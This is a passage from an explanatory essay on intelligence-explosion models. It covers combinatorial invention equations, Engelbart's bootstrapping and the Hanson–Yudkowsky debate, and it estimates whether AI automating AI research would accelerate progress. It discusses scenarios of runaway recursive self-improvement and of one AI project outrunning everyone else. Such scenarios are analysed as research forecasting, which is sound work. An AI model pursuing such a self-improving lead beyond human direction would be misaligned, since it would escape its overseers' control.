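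Napolitano and colleagues found a single autocatalytic set, which grew over the period. In the early 1980s it consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and accounted for about 10% of patents. By 2010 it covered about half of the classes, and electricity had become its most important area. In the last decade of the data, the set accounted for almost 80% of patents. The average number of patents per class kept rising inside the set but fluctuated around a constant level outside it. At the start, classes outside the set had about half as many patents on average as those inside, and by 2011 they had a tenth as many.

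Napolitano and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the links drive innovation. But a class might also enter the set because it had grown, since having more patents gives cleaner data and makes its links easier to detect. The comparison uses each year's membership, so a class that grew first and joined later still raises the average inside the set. A better test would take the members in, say, 1985 and compare their later growth with that of outside classes that were the same size at the time. Even then, a boom in demand for electronics could produce both the patents and the links.

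### When the total explodes and when it doesn't

Cortês and colleagues explain the explosion in the TAP equation for the case where combinations of every size are equally likely to work. Each extra item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next item takes at most half as long to arrive as the one before. The waits shrink like the doubling times of d*x*/d*t* = *x*², so infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.

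Steel and colleagues proved that even if items combine only in pairs, the total is certain to become infinite in finite time, as long as nothing drops out of use. If items drop out at a constant rate, the collection either explodes or dies out completely. In ten simulations where 1% of items dropped out per step, seven collections exploded and three died out.

Delaying the explosion takes very fine tuning of the dropout rate. In one case that Cortês and colleagues calculated, the explosion came after 85 steps with no dropouts, and after 686 steps with a dropout rate only 0.02% below the level that would have held the total steady.

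Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, got a wider range of outcomes by letting inventions age. An old invention remains in the count, but people combine it with others less and less often. In one version, the chance that inventors use an invention falls with the number of later inventions raised to the power −*γ*, where *γ* (gamma) measures how fast inventions age. If each new invention combines *k* old ones, the total *N* grows at a rate proportional to

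*N*ᵏ⁽¹⁻ᵞ⁾

The total explodes, meaning it becomes infinite in finite time, if the exponent *k* × (1 − *γ*) is greater than 1. For pairs, *k* is 2, so the total explodes when *γ* is 0.3, which makes the exponent 1.4. When *γ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and growth is steadily exponential. When *γ* is 0.6, growth is slower than exponential. A modest difference in how quickly inventions become obsolete therefore determines whether the total explodes.

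Solé and colleagues also tried a version in which inventions become obsolete so fast that only recent ones matter. If inventors can draw on only the latest 1,000 inventions, they always have 499,500 pairs to try, so new inventions arrive at a constant rate. Early on, when few inventions are obsolete, the total accelerates almost as it would if none ever became obsolete. Early acceleration is therefore poor evidence that an explosion will follow.

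Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, describe another way that technologies can combine without their number exploding. US patents carry codes for the technologies they draw on, and Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of codes. Until 1980 the number of codes rose roughly linearly while the number of patents rose exponentially, as their model predicts. The total doesn't explode because a new patent rarely becomes a new ingredient for later technologies. They estimate that it took about 821 patents to add one code in 2020.

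These two teams drew opposite conclusions from US patents. Solé and colleagues fitted an explosive curve to the data from 1980 to 2010, and the curve became infinite in 2027. Bellina and colleagues fitted an exponential to the data from 1900 onwards and found no explosion. Solé and colleagues warn that it is "far from simple" to decide which stretch of the data to use, because changes at the patent office also affected the numbers.

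The date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite depends heavily on where the data end. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an explosive curve to world population since the year 1 and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. Bellina and colleagues refitted the curve with data up to 2020 and got 2084. They add that a fit made in Charlemagne's time would have given a date 300 years ahead, and one made in Napoleon's time a date only 30 years ahead.

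The infinity is partly a product of the mathematics, because an equation that advances in separate steps, like the one in the table, never reaches it.

### Value, evidence and limits

In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) tested the equation against 2,000 years of world economic output and US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution was an explosion of combinations, and "inevitable" once the process had begun.

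The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls this an exercise in curve-fitting. Koppl and colleagues hold the success rates fixed, but these depend on patent law, funding, regulation and the persistence of particular inventors. Bad enough institutions could push the rates to zero, and then nothing would be inevitable. Diamond adds that the equation doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution started in England.

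The complaint about fitting is hard to answer, since nobody can count the technologies of the year 1000. ProSocial World (2025), which favours the equation, concedes that this makes it hard to judge how closely the equation fits. Economic output is the usual substitute for a count, but Steel and colleagues admit that it can be a coarse measure, because pumping oil adds a great deal to output with fairly simple technology. They also mention another explanation for the same curve, in which outside changes such as mass production and international transport raised the growth rate over a century or two.

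Counting items also ignores how much each is worth, so a new shade of paint counts as much as the first antibiotic. Diamond argues that most of the benefit of new technology has come from breakthroughs such as antibiotics, electric light and air conditioning, which are poorly captured by measures of output.

Counting items can give very different results from adding up their value. Suppose the tenth item is worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. Between steps 11 and 12 in the table, the number of items grows from 75 to 3 × 10²¹, but their total value grows only from about 5 times the value of the first item to about 50 times. Conversely, a few very good combinations could transform an economy while barely changing the count.

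Real growth also has limits that the equation leaves out. To reach step 12, each of the world's eight billion people would have to come up with about 400 billion inventions in a single step. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but they leave it for future work. The equation also does not account for the possibility that good ideas become harder to find, because its success rates fall for larger combinations but not over time.

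Bellina and colleagues say that models without outside limits can't predict a slowdown. World population may already be slowing in a way their model misses. Their fitted model implies that population should now grow by about 120 million people a year, but the actual increase from 2020 to 2023 averaged about 75 million. They describe these figures as in line with each other, although the model's figure is 60% too high.

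For AI, the important quantity is *α*, which combines the share of combinations that would work with the share that people try. An AI system that tests many ideas with little effort would raise the second share. In the TAP equation, doubling *α* roughly halves the wait for the explosion. If only recent inventions matter, as in the fast-ageing model of Solé and colleagues, the pace of invention eventually becomes constant, and doubling *α* only doubles that pace. A burst of new results after better AI tools arrive is therefore compatible with both models. Neither model includes the possibility that AI keeps raising *α* as it improves.

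## Computers, networks and the claim that the explosion is already under way

Some inventions help people think, remember and work together, and people can then use those abilities to make better inventions. Vinge's term "intelligence amplification" describes the first half of this feedback loop. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, tried to build such a loop in the 1960s. Some writers think that a much larger version has been running ever since, and that it is the intelligence explosion Good predicted.

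### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In 1962 Engelbart, then at the Stanford Research Institute, drew up a plan to make people better at solving complex problems. He thought this ability depended not only on the brain but also on a person's tools, language and working methods, which engineers could redesign together. He imagined someone at a screen who moves sentences around, links each claim to the claims that support it, and has the computer draw the argument as a diagram.

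Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers. Their improvement is fairly easy to judge, because a program either works or doesn't. The research would also involve a lot of programming, so the researchers could use their own results. A group of four to six people would build tools for their own work and then use those tools to build better ones. If they saw no obvious gain after a year or so, they would measure more carefully. Engelbart recalled in *Bootstrapping in your organization and community* that he first used the word "bootstrapping" for feeding the laboratory's output back into the laboratory.

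He later described the plan in terms of three activities, which *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* sets out. Activity A is an organisation's ordinary work, such as building aircraft. B improves how people do A, and C improves how they do B. According to the page, more effort on C will move an organisation from incremental to exponential improvement.

Adding a third level isn't enough to produce exponential growth. Suppose B adds a fixed amount to A's output every year, so that output rises in a straight line. If C then adds a fixed amount to B's yearly contribution, A's output rises with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but eventually slower than any exponential. For exponential growth, the people doing C must get better at C in proportion to how good they already are. All three activities depend on how well people solve hard problems together, so Engelbart expected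 gains in that skill to speed up further gains. Even with that feedback, the doubling time would be constant, as in a savings account.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what Engelbart's experience implied for AI. Hanson began by saying that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid one another in a circle, and he expected a set of tools to improve fastest when the circle is short and the aid is strong.

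Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a promising set of this kind and spends millions improving it. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps its best tools for its own toolmakers. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

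In Hanson's view, Engelbart came closer than anyone to trying it. He understood very early how well computer tools could improve one another, and he led a skilled team for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text the web now runs on. Yet it "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

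Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have made much difference. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of toolmakers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds could do without that community if UberTool couldn't.

A single team that ran out of money is weak evidence about how strong such a loop can be. Engelbart blamed the failure more specifically on the work's move into the commercial world, where the research that had supported it "kind of got lost" and nobody fed the results back into a laboratory any more. Unlike UberTool, he also never meant to keep his tools secret. His story does support the narrower conclusion that an early lead in tools that improve one another isn't enough for a small group to outrun everyone else.

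### Tools that leave the brain as it is

Yudkowsky accepted that narrower conclusion but explained it differently. He thought Engelbart's loop was weak because the tools left the brain unchanged. A word processor saves writers from retyping a page, but they still have to think of good sentences and arguments. If handling the text is a tenth of the work of writing, a machine that did it instantly would raise a writer's output by only 11%. Someone who overestimates tenfold how much of the work a tool takes over might expect a 20% improvement and get 2%.

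The loop depends on how much the tools help people invent better tools. Yudkowsky used the example of a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Some compilers also rewrite the code to run faster. If such a compiler were applied to its own code, it might become 50% faster, but it would be no better at finding improvements, so a second round would gain nothing. Similarly, a 50% rise in a team's productivity might lead to a further 10% and then a further 1%, after which the process would stop with the team about 67% more productive than at the start.

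A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% rise in its productivity speeds up that progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both limits if it could do more and more of the outside world's intellectual work itself. So he and Hanson largely agreed about why Engelbart's team could not have pulled ahead, but disagreed about whether an AI project would depend on outsiders in the same way.

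To show what a strong loop would look like, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who are software running on the chips they design. Suppose computing speed doubles with every 18 months of work the engineers experience. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine calendar months, the third four and a half, and so on. If speed rises in steps like this, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Physical limits would end the process long before that, and Yudkowsky said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". But it shows how much can change when an improvement speeds up the researchers and not just their equipment.

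Hanson objected that things can help one another grow without the growth accelerating, and that the model left out factors that even simple models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky agreed that a feedback loop need not produce accelerating growth. The 36-month result depends on the assumption that a fixed amount of thinking always doubles chip speed.

### Can anyone design chips without chips?

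Some readers of the debate replied that Engelbart's idea had worked after all, and that the UberTool was computing as a whole. Nobody could arrange billions of transistors on a new chip without using existing chips, and the internet lets people all over the world improve the tools. On this view, Hanson was looking for the feedback loop inside one team, but it ran through all of society.

Yudkowsky estimated the strength of this larger loop by imagining that engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers from ten years earlier, or received sealed computers from ten years in the future. If the loop were strong, the pace of chip improvement would change dramatically. He guessed that the doubling time would only move from 18 months to 17 or 19, because he thought Intel's progress depended mostly on other things, such as salaries and factories. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

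In the comments on the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a reader named Jed, who wrote as someone with experience of Intel's design work, estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving it takes many physical experiments, which Jed assumed faster computers wouldn't help with. Engineers would therefore try far more radical designs, but the number of transistors per chip would rise no faster than before. With much weaker computers, new designs would appear much more slowly.

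Jed's answer suggests that one part of the loop was strong and another was weak, so Yudkowsky could be roughly right about transistor counts but wrong about design. But this is one person's informed guess, and nobody has tested it by experiment.

Jed added that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The essay *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway) offers an explanation. Each generation of computers helps to design the next, but designing the next one in the same time takes twice as much computing power. The table compares three cases in which the design work doubles with each generation and the first design takes a year.

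| Computing power per generation | First design | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Doubles | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Quadruples | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

Progress would become very slow without new computers. New computers keep it at a constant pace, and it accelerates only if computing power grows faster than the difficulty of the work. The readers were therefore right that chipmakers need chips, but the loop may only have kept progress steady. Another commenter asked Jed how much of Moore's law came from the growing number of researchers in the industry, and nobody in the discussion could give a figure.

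The essay goes further and treats the pattern as close to a general law, in which each doubling of resources yields roughly the same gain in ability. In chess programs, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. A commenter replied that better methods can beat such a trend. When cryptographers challenged people to factor a 129-digit number, the estimated wait was at least hundreds of years, even if computers kept getting faster. New algorithms made the factoring possible far sooner.

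### Tyler's case that the explosion has begun

Yudkowsky attributed the argument about chips to Tim Tyler, a regular participant in these discussions. Tyler's essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* argues more broadly that people and their machines together already form an intelligent system that can modify itself, which he thinks is all the process needs. Good had tied the explosion to an ultraintelligent machine, which nobody had built, and Tyler thinks that requirement is too strict.

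The argument depends on broad definitions. Tyler's short talk of the same name defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into motor output to reach goals with limited resources. By this definition, a company, or a person with a search engine, can be more intelligent than a person alone. The talk defines an explosion as exponential growth caused by a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb.

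Much of Tyler's evidence comes from programming. When he started, he wrote in machine code and spent much of his time fitting programs into 32 kilobytes of memory. Later, programs took over much of this work by translating code from languages that are easier for people to use, managing memory, rearranging existing code, and looking for errors. Tyler expected machines to take on more of the work until they wrote most of the code, and expected people to check it less and less as they came to trust it. The first part of this forecast has come true at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code.

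Tyler sees no reason to expect a sudden change when machines reach human level, because he thinks there is no single human level. Machines have overtaken people in one field after another for decades. A machine that was "roughly human-level" overall would probably be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. He argues that by the time people were no longer involved at all, machines would already be doing most of the work and progress would be rapid.

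This is a good argument against expecting everything to change on the day a machine matches a human, but gradual automation can still lead to a late jump. Suppose people do a tenth of the work on a project at their usual speed, and machines do the rest almost instantly. The project can then go at most ten times as fast as before. If people do only a hundredth, it can go a hundred times as fast. Going from 10% to 1% hands only another 9% of the work to machines but makes a tenfold difference to the speed. Whether that happens depends on how fast the machines are and how long people still have to wait for things like Jed's physical experiments.

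Tyler also explains why people could be inside an intelligence explosion and not recognise it. They see that humans design the machines and that individual humans aren't getting more intelligent, and conclude that the explosion can't have started. Tyler calls this a fallacy because the real designers are networks of people with machines, and both the machines and the networks keep improving. He is right to look at the network, since a test of only the engineers' unaided abilities would miss any improvement in what they can do with their tools. But the number of people in the network has grown too, so an improvement in the whole network doesn't show how much of it came from the loop.

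The online discussion suggested another reason. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity was exploding compared with the rest of nature, but he wanted to reserve the word for things that go very fast relative to the observer. A reader answered that the explosion would then always seem about a dozen doublings away to anyone who was part of it. This is true of steady exponential growth. A dozen doublings multiply a quantity by about 4,000, so at every point on the curve the present looks ordinary and the future looks explosive. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the shape of the curve that an explosion began at any particular date.

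### Brains and their size

Tyler traces the explosion back to the first animal brains. He quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, 550 million years ago. That comes to about 37 doublings, or a hundred-billion-fold increase. This growth is an explosion by Tyler's definition, but its doubling time stayed constant, so the growth rate didn't increase.

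Moravec adds that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two, roughly ten million times as fast as brain size did. The apparent acceleration comes from comparing the size of brains with the speed of computers, which don't belong to one growth curve. Neither figure measures intelligence as Tyler defines it.

Human evolution suggests that brain size can be a poor guide to ability. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* notes that brains in the human lineage grew about threefold over five or six million years, while our ancestors went from almost no symbolic thought to language and arithmetic. The essay argues that this leap happened because ape brains were already highly developed in other respects and lacked only symbolic thought. It considers a similar leap in AI unlikely because engineers have worked on every promising ability and can copy one another's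 advances, which species mostly can't do.

If that account is right, a fairly smooth increase in brain size led to an abrupt change in what brains could do. This weakens Tyler's case, because there could be a threshold on his smooth curve too, but it doesn't show that AI will have one.

### The test against economic growth

Economic output is a crude measure of what people and machines can do together, but estimates of it go back a long way. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long output took to double, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong compiled. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

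| Period | Years to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1000–1570 | about 600 | 0.1% |
| 1570–1765 | about 200 | 0.35% |
| 1765–1860 | about 100 | 0.7% |
| 1860–1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1900–1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940–1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1960–1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1975–1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| After 1995 | more than 20 | less than 3.5% |

Until about 1975, the figures fit an accelerating, self-reinforcing process, with the doubling time falling from a thousand years to 15. The early estimates are very uncertain, but no plausible error in them would account for a change that large.

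After 1975, world output took longer to double, even as personal computers and then the internet spread around the world. Output has recently grown by about 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. If it had kept doubling every 15 years, it would have reached ten times its 1975 level by 2025. Doubling once by 1995 and then growing by 3% a year would bring it to a little under five times that level.

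Slower population growth accounts for a large part of this slowdown. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. Subtracting population growth from output growth gives growth per person of nearly 3% a year from 1960 to 1975 and a little over 2% now. The slowdown is milder per person, but growth still shows no sign of accelerating.

Productivity in the United States, where businesses adopted computers early, shows a similar pattern. Output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, and by about half that from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. It then grew quickly for about a decade while companies took up computers and the internet, before slowing again. In the 2020s it has grown by around 2% a year. Like Yudkowsky's compiler, computers probably raised growth for a while, but they did not make it keep rising.

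The figures count against the prediction in Tyler's talk that "the existing accelerating trend will continue", because at the scale of the whole economy the trend had already stopped. They don't refute the claim that a loop exists. Without computers, growth might have slowed much more, just as chip design would have. Output also includes many things that better computers do little to speed up, such as building houses and caring for the sick, so a fast-growing loop in a small part of the economy could be almost invisible in the total.

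### Where the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement between Tyler and his critics is about what "explosion" means. Both sides accept that people use machines to design better machines. If exponential growth through a chain reaction counts as an explosion, one has been under way for a very long time. If growth must keep accelerating, the economic record shows an explosion that lasted until about 1975. If machines must improve themselves without human researchers, as Good had in mind, computers and networks have not produced an explosion.

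Tyler and Yudkowsky still expect different outcomes. Tyler expects the pace of progress to change gradually as people hand over their work, and thinks past trends are a reasonable guide. He also thinks a single decisive event in one place is unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks a project could speed up sharply and leave everyone else behind once its AI does most of the research into improving itself.

An AI company that uses better models than it sells resembles UberTool more closely than Engelbart's team did. If its private models make it better at building the next ones, and it depends little on outside advances, its lead should keep growing. If useful insights mostly come from outside or spread quickly, competitors should stay close behind even while the whole industry speeds up. A stable gap would support Hanson's doubts that one company could pull far ahead, but it wouldn't show that AI progress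 as a whole is steady.

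## When AI that helps AI research makes progress accelerate

A company whose AI did all of its research would have the loop that Good imagined. Its progress would accelerate only if the amount of research the AI did grew fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding each new improvement. Economists compare the two with a simple equation, and several groups have recently tried to estimate its parameters for AI.

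### The growth equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Its growth rate, *g*, is

*g* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*R* is research input, which includes the work of people and AI systems and the experiments they run, and *c* is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. At λ = 1, doubling research makes software grow twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, software that is four times better grows half as fast for the same amount of research. The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this kind in 1995 to describe technology in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build their models of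 AI on it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

If people do the research and their number stays the same, *g* falls as software improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *S* then doubles the amount of research, so *R* rises in step with *S*, and *g* varies as

*S*^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research.

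The table follows three cases through ten doublings of software, a roughly thousandfold improvement, in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | doubled | unchanged | halved |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |

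A loop above the threshold can still accelerate slowly. The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, *r* is again 1.2, but ten doublings raise the growth rate by only 7%.

### Why harder ideas don't settle it

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. The effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling at about the same pace. Each researcher in 2014 therefore added about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

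This is good evidence that β is above zero, but acceleration after automation depends on whether β is larger than λ. When growth is steady, the benefit of extra research exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so *r* equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes *r* roughly 5. If chips had done all the research into better chips, with no other limits, progress would have accelerated strongly. But people did the research, and many more of them were needed to keep the growth rate constant.

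In the US economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown by more than 4% a year since the 1930s and productivity by much less, so *r* is well below 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the first would have accelerated if its number of researchers had grown as fast as its output.

### Estimates for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for five kinds of software.

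| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research input by the number of researchers in a field, which misses changes in their skill or computing power.

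Forethought then adjusts the figures for AI as a whole. Better post-training and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might double *r*. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, and counting those might double *r* again. These two adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. Holding the number of chips fixed lowers it to about 0.5 to 2, because past progress may have depended partly on growing computing power for experiments. All three adjustments are judgement calls. Halving the estimates in the table, as the last adjustment does to the range, would by itself take three of the five from above 1 to below it.

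Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found similar uncertainty. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models all range from below 1 to above 1, and they consider the underlying data on research inputs and results very imperfect.

The first year after full automation would look very different at the two ends of such a range. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and expects the doubling time to drop to a month or two once AI can do all the research. This is because the chips that trained a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and later perhaps millions. The value of *r* affects only how the pace changes after this initial jump.

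Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At *r* = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows down, but software still improves 32-fold in 300 days. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to the current pace of AI progress, including gains from better and more numerous chips. At *r* = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into about 80 days. *r* would have to fall below 1 before then, because research can't improve software beyond its physical limits. These figures assume that λ is 1. If it were 0.5, each doubling at *r* = 3 would take 79% as long as the one before, instead of 63%.

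### Software, chip design and chip factories

Software is only one of the things AI could improve. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three feedback loops and gives a rough probability that each would be enough to sustain acceleration once AI does all the work in it. These probabilities leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress.

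| Loop | Estimate of *r* | Chance that it accelerates alone | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | training runs, up to several months |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | designing and making new chips, often more than a year |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | building factories, usually several years |

The estimate for chip technology starts from a historical *r* of about 5 for all research inputs. Forethought reduces this to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs, doubles it because better chips also let companies train more capable models, and then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will already be gone. The 65% chance is lower than an *r* of 4 might suggest, partly because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

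Chip production needs physical labour, so this loop requires robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, which gives *r* = 1, and any improvement in the robots would push *r* higher. Scarce raw materials would push it lower, although Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. This is the loop most likely to accelerate, but it would probably take the longest to get going.

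When several loops run at once, Forethought adds their values of *r*. This works because how much research AI can do depends on the number and quality of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A software loop with *r* = 0.6 and a chip loop with *r* = 0.5 would each slow down alone, but together they reach 1.1, so progress accelerates.

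Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would already be 96%. The lower figure makes sense because the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did little to help research.

### Two economic models from 2026

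Adding up *r* assumes that every loop feeds the same pool of research. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a more general theory in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, which allows progress in one field to help each of the others by a different amount. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the output of new software by 0.7% and of new chip designs by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises the output of new chip designs by 0.7% and of new software by 0.4%. If both improve by 1%, the output of each rises by 1.1%. Output grows faster than the stock it adds to, so progress accelerates, although neither field's progress would accelerate on its own. In larger networks, progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue, a single number that summarises all the links, is above 1.

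The network can also include money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This can happen inside a single company without visibly affecting the economy. Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for such a network, assuming that chips and data accumulate in proportion to income. The condition involves five further quantities, including how much capability adds to income, and the researchers have not yet tried to estimate whether it holds.

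They do offer a rough calculation for the loop that runs through research alone. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Progress meets this condition if the product of three quantities is above 1:

- the returns to research, *r*
- the response of research input to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to software efficiency

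Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They also use a figure that implies each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With these values, progress accelerates if each extra ECI point raises research input by at least 15%. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research input, so research input doubles about as often as software efficiency does.

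Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Nobody has published that figure, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to meet the condition, though the gain per point is probably rising.

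The result is sensitive to *r*. The tripling of software efficiency refers only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all software, which would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7% a point, less than 9%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the required gain is higher. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers the companies would have to publish.

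A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% a point, the loop has about 0.56 of the strength needed to reach the threshold. Like Turing's pile below the critical size, it multiplies whatever people put into it. If the strength stayed at 0.56, AI progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times the rate that outside inputs alone would produce (1/(1 − 0.56)). Until then, observers would see progress speed up and might mistake this for the start of a runaway.

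Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that step's computing power by a factor of a hundred reduces the total by only about half, and the other step then limits further savings. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some parts of the process also have little room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and has so far taken only the low-hanging ones.

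In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether experiments set the limit

The most disputed limit is the computing power available for experiments. AI researchers learn a lot by training models and seeing what happens. If AI suddenly supplied a hundred times as much thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new AI systems doing research might have to wait to run their experiments.

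How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. The table shows how much research input would rise if research labour increased 100-fold with the same chips, assuming labour and chips start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research input |
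|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 30-fold |

In the top row, even unlimited labour could at most double research input, so a software loop would die out however clever the AI researchers were. In the bottom row, more labour could increase research input without limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and got opposite answers. In the basic version, labour and computing power are good substitutes. In the second version, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, the two inputs hardly substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu included model size because experiments on small models may be a poor guide to large ones. With four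 companies and about a decade of data, it is hard to tell which version is right.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI researchers to find ways around the limit. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Many careful AI workers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools around a model, need few large experiments.

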